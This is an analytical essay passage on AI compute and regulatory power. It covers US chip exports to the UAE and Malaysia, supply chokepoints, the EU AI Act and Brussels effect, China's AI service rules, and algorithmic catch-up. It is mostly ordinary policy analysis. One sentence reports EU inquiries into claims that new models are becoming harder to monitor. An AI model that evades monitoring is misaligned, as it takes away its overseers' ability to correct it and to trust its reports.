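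The UAE accepted conditions beyond payment. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. According to the White House, the UAE promised in the May 2025 deal to align its national security regulations more closely with those of the United States, and to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

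Chip supplies lagged behind the announcements. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to receive up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At about two kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, or 7% of Stargate UAE's planned power.

An authorisation also doesn't guarantee delivery, and public delivery figures are scarce. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s (about 6,800 H100s) in the UAE and had licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s. G42's deliveries are harder to establish. Nvidia said in October 2026 that its plans for the region had not changed despite the conflict with Iran (Combs 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*), but that is evidence only of its intentions.

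The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) removed the licence requirement for AI chips for the Emirati government and approved companies on 10 July 2026. The approved companies include G42, its sister company Core42, and American companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Every other buyer in the UAE still needs a licence, and BIS decides who joins the list.

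One condition requires the two Emirati AI companies on the list to become US companies by 6 April 2027, or apply again to keep their status. If they become US companies, the chips will still be in Abu Dhabi, but the US will have nationality jurisdiction over the companies that own or run them. The UAE would have more compute on its territory, but some of it would no longer count as Emirati-owned.

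The UAE did gain influence over how Washington treats it. It joined a group of countries with easier access to American military and industrial goods, and it is the only member of that group outside the multilateral export-control agreements. But the July rule gives it no say over how developers train or test models, in the UAE or anywhere else. It can still write rules for data centres in its territory. Enforcing rules that Washington disliked would put future chip deliveries at risk, and there is no public sign that the UAE has tried.

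### Malaysia: a large host under new restrictions

Malaysia built its data centres with much less American supervision. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). From May 2025, its companies could import American AI chips without a licence, while the UAE, a formal US defence partner, still needed one.

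The two countries changed places within five months. In November 2026, Washington began requiring licences for chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because the chips could be diverted. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt, which favours American ownership there too.

Banking executives said that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled even before the rule took effect (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Many projects depend on demand from Chinese companies (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*).

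Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, responded by telling data centres to comply with the American rules. The government planned to notify all 117 approved projects once Washington officially set out the requirements, and was investigating alleged re-exports (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). It was also considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of advanced chips, according to the South Korean outlet iNews24's *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (2026). Such a law would give Malaysia more power to make rules at home, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues could fairly count it as regulation that only a host can carry out. But American pressure prompted the proposal, and the law would mainly enforce American policy.

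### Chokepoints without many data centres

Nobody could make Nvidia's best chips without the Netherlands and Taiwan, yet neither country had many GPU regions in the 2023 cloud census.

The Dutch government has used its position mainly to restrict trade with China, largely at American urging. It has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 it began to require licences for some older models. In September 2024 it extended its licensing requirement to two more models, which ASML had previously needed American licences to export. The Netherlands regained some authority from Washington through this change, but only over who approves a sale.

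Evidence of Dutch influence on AI rules is weak. In 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first international summit on responsible military AI, where dozens of countries, including the United States and China, supported a joint statement. But the Netherlands has long hosted international courts and conferences, and the government did not make access to ASML's machines depend on supporting the statement.

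Taiwan has used chips for a diplomatic purpose at least once. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had been pressing it to move its representative office out of Pretoria. Taiwan suspended the restrictions within days, after South Africa asked for talks. Its position in the supply chain has not secured it a place in international talks on AI. It is not a member of the United Nations, and it was not among the 28 countries that signed the declaration at the first AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023.

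Taiwan and the Netherlands also rely on the United States for their security, Taiwan especially. Neither could easily threaten to stop supplying the American chip industry, and if supply did stop, TSMC and ASML would lose their most important customers. A chokepoint is therefore much more useful against a country that its holder can risk offending.

For this reason, a chokepoint may be more useful for protecting a country than for making rules. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) recommends finding one in almost every future it considers. A chokepoint would be most valuable if AI advances quickly and the best models stay far ahead of cheap alternatives, because the United States would then have strong reasons to restrict access, as it briefly did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. A country that supplied something essential could make the United States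 reluctant to cut it off. That would secure the country's access to the models without giving it a say in how developers build them.

### China's controls on rare earths

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. On 9 October 2025 it announced controls that resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. China would review exports case by case if they were for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

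Washington had just extended its own restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. On 10 November it suspended that extension for a year, under BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). In exchange, China suspended the October controls and promised general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

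China was the most direct of the countries that tried to influence who gets American technology, and its leverage did not come from hosting compute. It won a change in another country's export controls, but it did not ask Washington to change how American developers train, test or release models.

The United States has come closest to using chip exports to set AI rules. Its licence conditions already require some foreign data centres to check customers and keep out prohibited users. The Bureau of Industry and Security could also require buyers to audit large training runs or report dangerous capabilities, but its conditions so far have been about security, China and American supply. Supplier states have mostly used their leverage for trade aims. That may only mean they wanted trade concessions more than AI rules, so their record isn't evidence of what rules they could get if they tried.

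### Does power bring compute, or compute bring power?

Countries with a lot of compute also tend to be politically powerful. The UAE's case suggests that political power can lead to compute, because the country was politically valuable to Washington before it got the chips. The July 2026 rule lists Washington's reasons for easing access, including decades of cooperation against Iran, Emirati help in the war that began that February, trade, and over $1 trillion of investment in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the chips as a reward for that wartime help.

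Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of a Trump-linked cryptocurrency company. If the purchase affected the decision, access to compute depended on private money as well as alliances, but the compute would still be a result of influence rather than its source.

Alignment with the United States only partly explains who gets chips. Singapore is a close American security partner, but Washington put it and Malaysia under licensing in November over worries about diversion. The 2025 tiers would also have put Israel and Poland under quotas. No foreign government decides how much compute the United States has. The objection is strongest for countries that import nearly all their chips, the same countries for which the 2024 paper described compute as a route to regulatory power.

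Timing is one way to separate the two explanations. If hosting creates influence, a country's say over AI should grow after the data centres arrive, even if its relations with the supplier stay the same. Malaysia comes closest to such a case. Its data centres grew rapidly for five years, and at the end of that period it was asking Washington to explain the new rules. This is weak evidence against the simple version of the claim, since Malaysia is only one country and influence over AI may take longer to develop.

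The best argument that hosting chips gives a country power is that hardware is hard to take back. Once 35,000 accelerators are running in Abu Dhabi, they are under Emirati territorial jurisdiction. Washington can refuse to send more, but it can't collect the ones already there, and chips with a remote off-switch are still at the research stage. The UAE could therefore keep running open-weight models on those chips even after a serious quarrel with the United States.

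How long the advantage lasts depends on what the country wants to do. An AI chip can work for years, and a stock of old ones may be enough to run hospitals' AI tools or a government chatbot. But without new chips, the country's share of world compute shrinks much faster. If it starts with 2% and world compute grows 3.3-fold a year, its share falls to 0.6% after one year and below 0.2% after two. Frontier developers would soon have no reason to train there, and the country would lose whatever influence it had over their models.

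The supplier can also influence how its existing chips are used by threatening to withhold future ones. Under the November rule, data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence for it, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about earlier arrangements contestable. A Malaysian operator could ignore the deadline and keep its machines running, and American officials could not enter the building to stop it. But an operator that hopes to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips has a strong reason to comply.

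## Regulating AI through access to a market

Malaysian data centres follow American chip rules because they want to buy more chips. A government whose residents spend a lot on AI has leverage over sellers instead, because foreign developers want to keep selling to those residents. Lehdonvirta and colleagues mention this as the European Union's way to enforce AI rules. It relies on about 450 million fairly rich customers and a law on who may sell to them, and doesn't require data centres, chip factories or home-grown developers.

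### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread to countries that never adopted them. Companies change a product to meet EU rules, then sell the changed version everywhere because it's cheaper. Bradford expects this when the market is large, the regulator is competent, the rules are stricter than elsewhere, customers can't easily move out of the regulator's reach, and separate versions cost a lot.

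Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to a draft of the EU's AI Act. They distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies sell EU-compliant products abroad, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law. In their account a company first decides whether to stay in the EU, and then whether to sell the compliant version elsewhere. Simplified, it stays if:

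profit from the market > cost of complying there

And it sells one version worldwide if:

cost of keeping separate versions > cost of applying the rule elsewhere

The cost of applying the rule elsewhere includes any sales lost because customers abroad prefer the unrestricted product.

Suppose a developer has revenue of €10 billion a year, a fifth of it from the EU, and makes a profit there of €600 million before the cost of any AI rules. (All figures are invented.) Complying with the EU's rules costs €150 million a year, of which €100 million is fixed costs such as tests and paperwork, and €50 million depends on the number of European users. The developer still earns €450 million by staying, so it complies. The EU could make compliance up to four times as expensive before leaving became the better choice.

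Applying the rule to the other 80% of its business would cost the developer another €200 million. If the rule limits what data the developer may train on, a separate version for other countries would require training and maintaining a second model, which would cost €500 million, so the developer sells the European version everywhere. But if the rule only requires a label on AI-generated pictures, a switch that turns the label off outside Europe might cost €5 million, so the developer follows the rule only in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung call the first case "early forking" because the two versions have to differ from an early stage of development.

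A country that supplies 1% of the developer's revenue can't impose such rules alone. The developer earns €30 million of profit there, which doesn't cover the €100 million of fixed costs, so it would leave. If the country copies the EU's rules, however, the developer has already paid the fixed costs, and complying costs only another €2.5 million. Small markets so have a strong reason to match the rules of a large one.

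The developer could also stay and ignore the rules. A fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would be €300 million. With a one-in-four chance of a fine, the expected cost is €75 million, half the cost of complying. The fine alone makes ignoring the rules more expensive than complying only if the chance is above 50%. An order to take the product off the market is a stronger deterrent, since it puts the whole €600 million at risk.

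Nobody knows the EU's exact share of the AI market. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated it in three ways, using figures from around 2021. Europe spent $17 billion on AI, or 20% of the world total, but this includes spending by Norway and Switzerland, which are not in the EU. Estimates based on the EU's shares of the software market and of world economic output were 22% and about 15%. They concluded that the EU's share of the AI market was probably at least 15%, which is large enough to make most multinational companies consider carefully before leaving.

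### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The AI Act became law in August 2024. According to the amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026), it covers anyone, inside or outside the EU, who places a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Most of the documentation duties don't apply to open-weight models released under a free licence.

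The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. Developers have to test these models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models trained with less.

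Under this rule, compute counts toward the threshold wherever the chips are. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed passes it in about 29 days, whether the cluster is in Texas or Finland. A developer can avoid a host state's audit by renting chips in another country, but it can escape the AI Act only by giving up its European customers. The EU can therefore use compute to decide whom to regulate without controlling the compute itself.

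The disadvantage is that the Commission can't easily check a training run in Texas. In a November 2026 open letter, civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers report about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Hosting more training in Europe would let European inspectors visit the sites where it happens, but it wouldn't help them check runs elsewhere.

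The threshold is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The threshold was set for a handful of the largest developers but increasingly covers companies well behind the frontier, including European ones. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to help local firms. The Commission can raise it without a new law.

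### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission could not punish breaches of the model rules until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, test models, require developers to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

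Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) said that enforcement of these rules made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. That is a fair description of its legal powers, but the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff at the end of July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* also calls technical discussions with developers the "first tool of choice" for its AI Office, which oversees the model rules, and reserves formal powers for cases where discussions aren't enough.

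By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The open letter urged the Commission to follow up with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. No penalty has been made public so far, so it remains untested whether a developer would rather pay, comply or leave the market.

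Meanwhile, the EU had amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The Omnibus mainly postpones the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls machinery.

| Part of the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
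| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | New, in force since 2 December 2026 |
| Duty to train staff in AI | Reduced from ensuring that they know enough to supporting their learning |

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems count as high-risk, and extended some relief for small and medium-sized companies to those that have outgrown that category but are not yet large. But it strengthened the AI Office, which now oversees both the model and the system when a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). An American developer that sells a chatbot based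 on its own model therefore deals mainly with one regulator in Brussels.

Critics disagree about whether the changes went too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly delay its requirements. On that view, the high-risk rules will be just as burdensome when they apply.

### What developers did

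The easiest way to comply with the model rules is to sign the code of practice, a voluntary document that spells out what the duties involve. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that companies that sign can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developers are on the list.

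Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta had taken part in the drafting, along with over 1,000 other participants, according to the OECD. Refusing the code doesn't exempt a company from the Act, and Meta stayed in Europe. By July 2026 it had signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content (CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*).

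No major developer is known to have left the EU because of the model rules. Several companies delayed or withheld products, but mostly because of other European laws.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, two months after a wide release elsewhere | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models for images | In 2024 the licence excluded European companies and developers | Data protection |
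| Meta AI assistant | Arrived in March 2025, after Meta had paused its plans | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the US release | Digital Markets Act |
| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Withheld in June 2026 without a release date | Digital Markets Act |

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology companies to open their platforms to competitors. Apple says that regulators rejected every proposal it made for bringing Siri to the EU in compliance with the law (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Apple has an interest in blaming the regulators, and may also hope that disappointed customers will put pressure on Brussels. But it is giving up some European sales, so the burden of complying must matter to it.

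Siegmann and Anderljung anticipated that the EU's competition and content laws might affect how large companies deploy AI in Europe more than the AI Act would. They expected much of this effect to stay in Europe because companies can cheaply make separate versions of their products. Apple, for example, can leave a feature switched off on European phones and sell it unchanged in the United States.

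There is little evidence that the AI Act has changed behaviour outside Europe. The code asks developers of the most capable models to write a framework for assessing and limiting severe risks. A company that writes one for the EU will probably use it everywhere, since it has little reason to run separate tests for each continent. But Anthropic and OpenAI published such frameworks in 2023, before the EU had finished the Act, and many developers promised them at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The code may only have made these frameworks more detailed and harder to abandon. The duty to publish a summary of training data has a simpler effect abroad, because people in other countries can read the summary too.

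Earlier EU rules had more effect outside the EU. One study that Siegmann and Anderljung cite found that 58% of popular websites gave American users two of the main rights in the EU's data protection law, and Google and Facebook applied a voluntary EU code on hate speech worldwide. For the AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung expected the strongest de facto effect among high-risk systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. The Omnibus has postponed the rules for these systems, so their main prediction remains untested.

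Other governments have passed laws that resemble parts of the Act. In September 2025, California enacted a law requiring large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It applies above 10^26 FLOP of training compute. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also uses training compute to decide which systems are subject to extra safety duties. Siegmann and Anderljung had named California as a likely place for European rules to spread, but they also warn that a government may adopt a similar law independently because it faces the same problem.

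### American pressure and European lobbying

The US government objected to European digital rules well before the Omnibus. In August 2025 it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code of practice. That same month President Trump threatened countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory with higher tariffs and restrictions on American technology and chips. Four days earlier, the EU had said in a joint trade statement that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

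US pressure on the EU continued in November 2025, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December the US trade representative threatened restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral and the German software company SAP as possible targets.

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, in the middle of this dispute, but its details don't fit well with the explanation that Europe weakened its AI law because it needs American chips. American frontier developers had the most to gain from weaker rules for general-purpose models, but the Omnibus doesn't suspend or defer the duties for those models, as Steptoe points out. It postponed the high-risk rules, which also burden European banks, hospitals and manufacturers. It also gave the AI Office more power over American developers'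 products and added new bans.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause important parts of the Act for two years. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had argued in a widely read 2024 report on competitiveness that EU regulation was holding back European technology companies. Several governments, including Germany's and France's, wanted lighter rules for the same reason.

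The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late, as were the national bodies meant to oversee them, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). These delays were real, although lawmakers do have an interest in giving a technical reason for a political retreat. Because the standards were late, many companies would have had to obey rules in August 2026 without knowing what counted as compliance.

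European lobbying and late standards explain the Omnibus better than American pressure, though that pressure may have made it easier to agree on a delay. American companies also lobbied for lighter rules, and some of them sell high-risk systems. Even if Washington influenced the text, American computing power may not have been the reason, because European governments also worried about tariffs and American military support for Ukraine.

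American pressure could have more effect on enforcement, where it would be harder to detect. A regulator that fears retaliation can keep requesting information without ever imposing a fine. In early September 2025 the Commission reportedly held back a fine against Google's advertising business because of the trade talks, but it announced the €2.95 billion penalty within days, so pressure seems to have delayed the fine only briefly. The Commission's caution on AI models since August 2026 might come from fear of American retaliation, a small staff or a normal preference for talking to companies first, and it isn't yet clear from public evidence which explanation is right.

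### China's rules for public AI services

China made binding AI rules while the United States was restricting its access to chips. It regulated recommendation algorithms in early 2022, ahead of the EU. The United States introduced controls on advanced chips that October, and China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. These rules apply to services that produce text, images or other content for the public in mainland China, but not to research or companies' internal tools.

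China requires providers to respect copyright, protect users' personal information and keep their models from producing content that the government forbids, such as calls to overthrow the state. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and has to register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under a technical document from February 2024, the provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

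The chip controls didn't stop China from regulating AI through access to its market, because a company needs permission to serve the Chinese public whatever hardware it uses. The controls may have made Chinese models less capable, but companies can still follow the rules with weaker models. Foreign companies also adapt to reach Chinese customers. In February 2025, for example, Alibaba's chairman said that Apple had chosen Alibaba's AI for iPhones sold in China.

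China's power over AI services comes from more than access to its market, though. Its developers and their data centres are based in the country, and it can block foreign websites. If it had only the customers, its rules would be harder to enforce. The Chinese case mainly shows that a government can control the AI services its residents use without having the best chips.

China also softened its rules before they took effect. A draft from April 2023 required generated content to be true and accurate, and gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy and dropped the three-month deadline. Chinese companies and legal scholars had criticised the draft, and the government wanted its developers to catch up with American ones. China softened its rules without needing a threat from a foreign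 government, which makes it more plausible that the EU could also have retreated for domestic reasons.

Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that foreign companies would apply Chinese rules abroad, since many already make separate products for China, but they thought Chinese exports might spread those rules. Open-weight models have since given some support to the idea that exports could do this. After DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, users outside China found that it avoided questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre or repeated the Chinese government's position. A month later, the American company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer such questions. Chinese rules can therefore reach foreign users through a model, but anyone with enough skill and hardware can remove much of their effect.

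### If the supplier prefers to withdraw

A large market gives a government considerable power to make rules at home, and some influence over products sold abroad when separate versions are expensive to make. It also lets the government keep sellers out, but not force them to sell. If Apple would rather leave Siri AI off European iPhones, Europeans won't have it even if the Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act perfectly.

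The calculation also assumes that the developer is free to choose. When the US government barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's earnings in Europe made no difference. A developer's home government can override the influence of a foreign market, although it damages its own companies each time it does.

When the developer does get to choose between complying and leaving, the outcome depends on which side would lose more if it left. The developer in the example would lose the €450 million it earns in the EU after compliance costs. Its European customers pay €2 billion a year for its product and presumably value it at more than that. If they have no good alternative, they could lose more than the developer, and they would soon complain to European politicians. The threat to leave is weak if a rival offers something almost as good, because customers would then lose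 little.

China was well prepared for American AI companies to withdraw. When OpenAI blocked Chinese developers from its API in July 2024, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies quickly offered to take over the customers. The Chinese government's rules also covered these replacements. Europe has Mistral and can run open-weight models, but most of its AI services come from American companies.

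The EU can require American developers to test their models before selling them in Europe, but the size of its market has given it only modest weight in international negotiations. It has so far failed to persuade Trump to support a global agreement on AI, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The EU renewed its effort in November 2026, after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and hopes that a weaker president and public anger at technology companies will help.

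Compute therefore matters to market power mainly because companies need it, along with another model, if a developer withdraws its service. If European companies lack either one, the EU may have to give up either its rules or the product.

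## Whether better algorithms and open models make compute matter less

A country that loses an American AI service can switch to an open-weight model, and the hardware needed for a model of a given ability shrinks every year. Developers find better designs and training methods that use less compute, and others copy them. If this continues for long enough, control over hardware will give governments little control over AI. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a regulator monitoring large clusters would have to keep lowering the compute threshold for its rules, and that developers would eventually be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to notice. If a single consumer GPU were enough to train such a model, compute governance would probably be infeasible. Host states would have no large sites left to inspect, and a supplier state would have to withhold gaming computers.

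### Effective compute and catching up

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If developers can get the same result with a third of the FLOP they needed last year, efficiency has tripled. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats this as if everyone's stock of hardware had grown.

Suppose a country has a tenth of the leader's compute and gets no more. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the country can reproduce the leader's present results once efficiency has grown tenfold:

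g^t = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln g

At g = 3, that takes about 2.1 years. A country with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need 4.2 years, only twice as long.

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models, which found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models across many tests and finds faster rates. The fastest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a research institute that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI.

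| Estimate | g | Time to catch up from a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Study of 231 models | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | 2.3 years (1.2 to 4.0) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 6 | 1.3 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, second estimate | 9 (3 to 40) | 1.0 years (0.6 to 2.1) |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 0.8 years |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60 | 0.6 years |

MIRI's numbers are higher partly because they measure something else. They are based on the model that has reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far, so they include anything that helps a follower, including better data and copying from stronger models. That is arguably the right measure for a country trying to catch up, but it is very uncertain. MIRI's best guess is 20, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 200, so catching up could take from five months to more than three years.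 Epoch AI, which estimates that pretraining improves several times a year, also warns readers not to trust the specific numbers.

Past average rates of algorithmic progress may also be a poor guide to the future. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gain at 2023 levels of compute came from one invention, the transformer, and that the gain depends on scale. An earlier estimate put ten years of progress at 22,000-fold, but for very small models, trained with about 10^16 FLOP, the gain could be only 20-fold. A university with a few chips could therefore benefit far less than the earlier estimate suggests. This matters less to a country with a tenth of the leader's compute, which can still train models using hundreds of millions of times more compute than those small models.

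### The leader also gets more efficient

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the standard reply to the objection that better software makes compute matter less. They separate two effects of efficiency, which in their model includes cheaper hardware. Under the access effect, a given ability becomes cheaper to reach. In 2017, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000, and by 2021 it cost $5. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys more ability. The biggest spenders on compute also benefit from this effect, so they usually reach new abilities first, while older abilities spread to others.

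The catch-up formula leaves this out because it measures the distance to where the leader is now. By the time the follower gets there, the leader has better algorithms and more chips. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). With g = 3, the leader's effective compute therefore grows 15-fold a year. A country that always has a tenth of the leader's compute stays behind by

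ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years,

or about ten months. If the same country stops getting new chips, its lag grows by another seven months every year. Better algorithms therefore don't make a chip embargo pointless. The embargoed country keeps improving, but it falls further behind.

The formula assumes that everyone uses equally good methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed to reach the same ability. That is an extreme case, but it means a very good developer could make up for a tenfold shortage of chips. The study still attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while the algorithmic improvements that all developers shared brought a 7.5-fold gain. Technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier.

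Pilz and colleagues make an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute gives the leader no advantage there, and followers catch up. A government that wants AI to sort forms or transcribe meetings may soon need only an old model. But in a contest such as financial trading, a small lead can matter a great deal. The same is probably true of attacking and defending computer networks, so a country's compute may matter much more to its security than to its public services.

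### How far behind open models are

The gap between open-weight and closed models is a rough test of whether better algorithms and open models make compute matter less. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the open models people talk about now all come from China, whereas most used to come from Meta. The Chinese developers generally have fewer chips than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

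| What the comparison covers | Published | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI's index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI's index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber abilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

All four figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers mostly can't see. It suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost half, probably because developers can prepare for them. The real lag may be longer, because some of the "private" tests were not fully private and developers may have stronger closed models that they haven't released.

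These lags fit Pilz and colleagues' account better than the software objection. Open models keep reaching levels that were recently at the frontier, but they show no sign of overtaking closed ones. The increase in the lag from three months to four is too small to count as a trend. What users can do with open models has changed more than the lag has. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open models, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich.

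Followers also seem to need surprisingly little compute. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch AI's index and took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Less than six months later, the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about one-eleventh as much, according to Epoch AI. At g = 3, algorithmic progress would have taken more than two years to produce that saving. Epoch AI marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative, so the true saving may be smaller. But if the figure is roughly right, either OpenAI used far more compute than it needed or Kimi's developer benefited from something other than ordinary algorithmic progress.

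### DeepSeek

People on both sides of this argument cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a training run in unusual detail. The run used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. It took 2.788 million GPU hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a similar or slightly weaker model, took 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

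DeepSeek saved compute in several ways. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), so it does far less arithmetic than a model that uses them all. The company also stored many numbers with 8 bits instead of 16. And it arranged the work so that the chips calculated while they exchanged data, which reduced the harm from slow connections. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. For V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives

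6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

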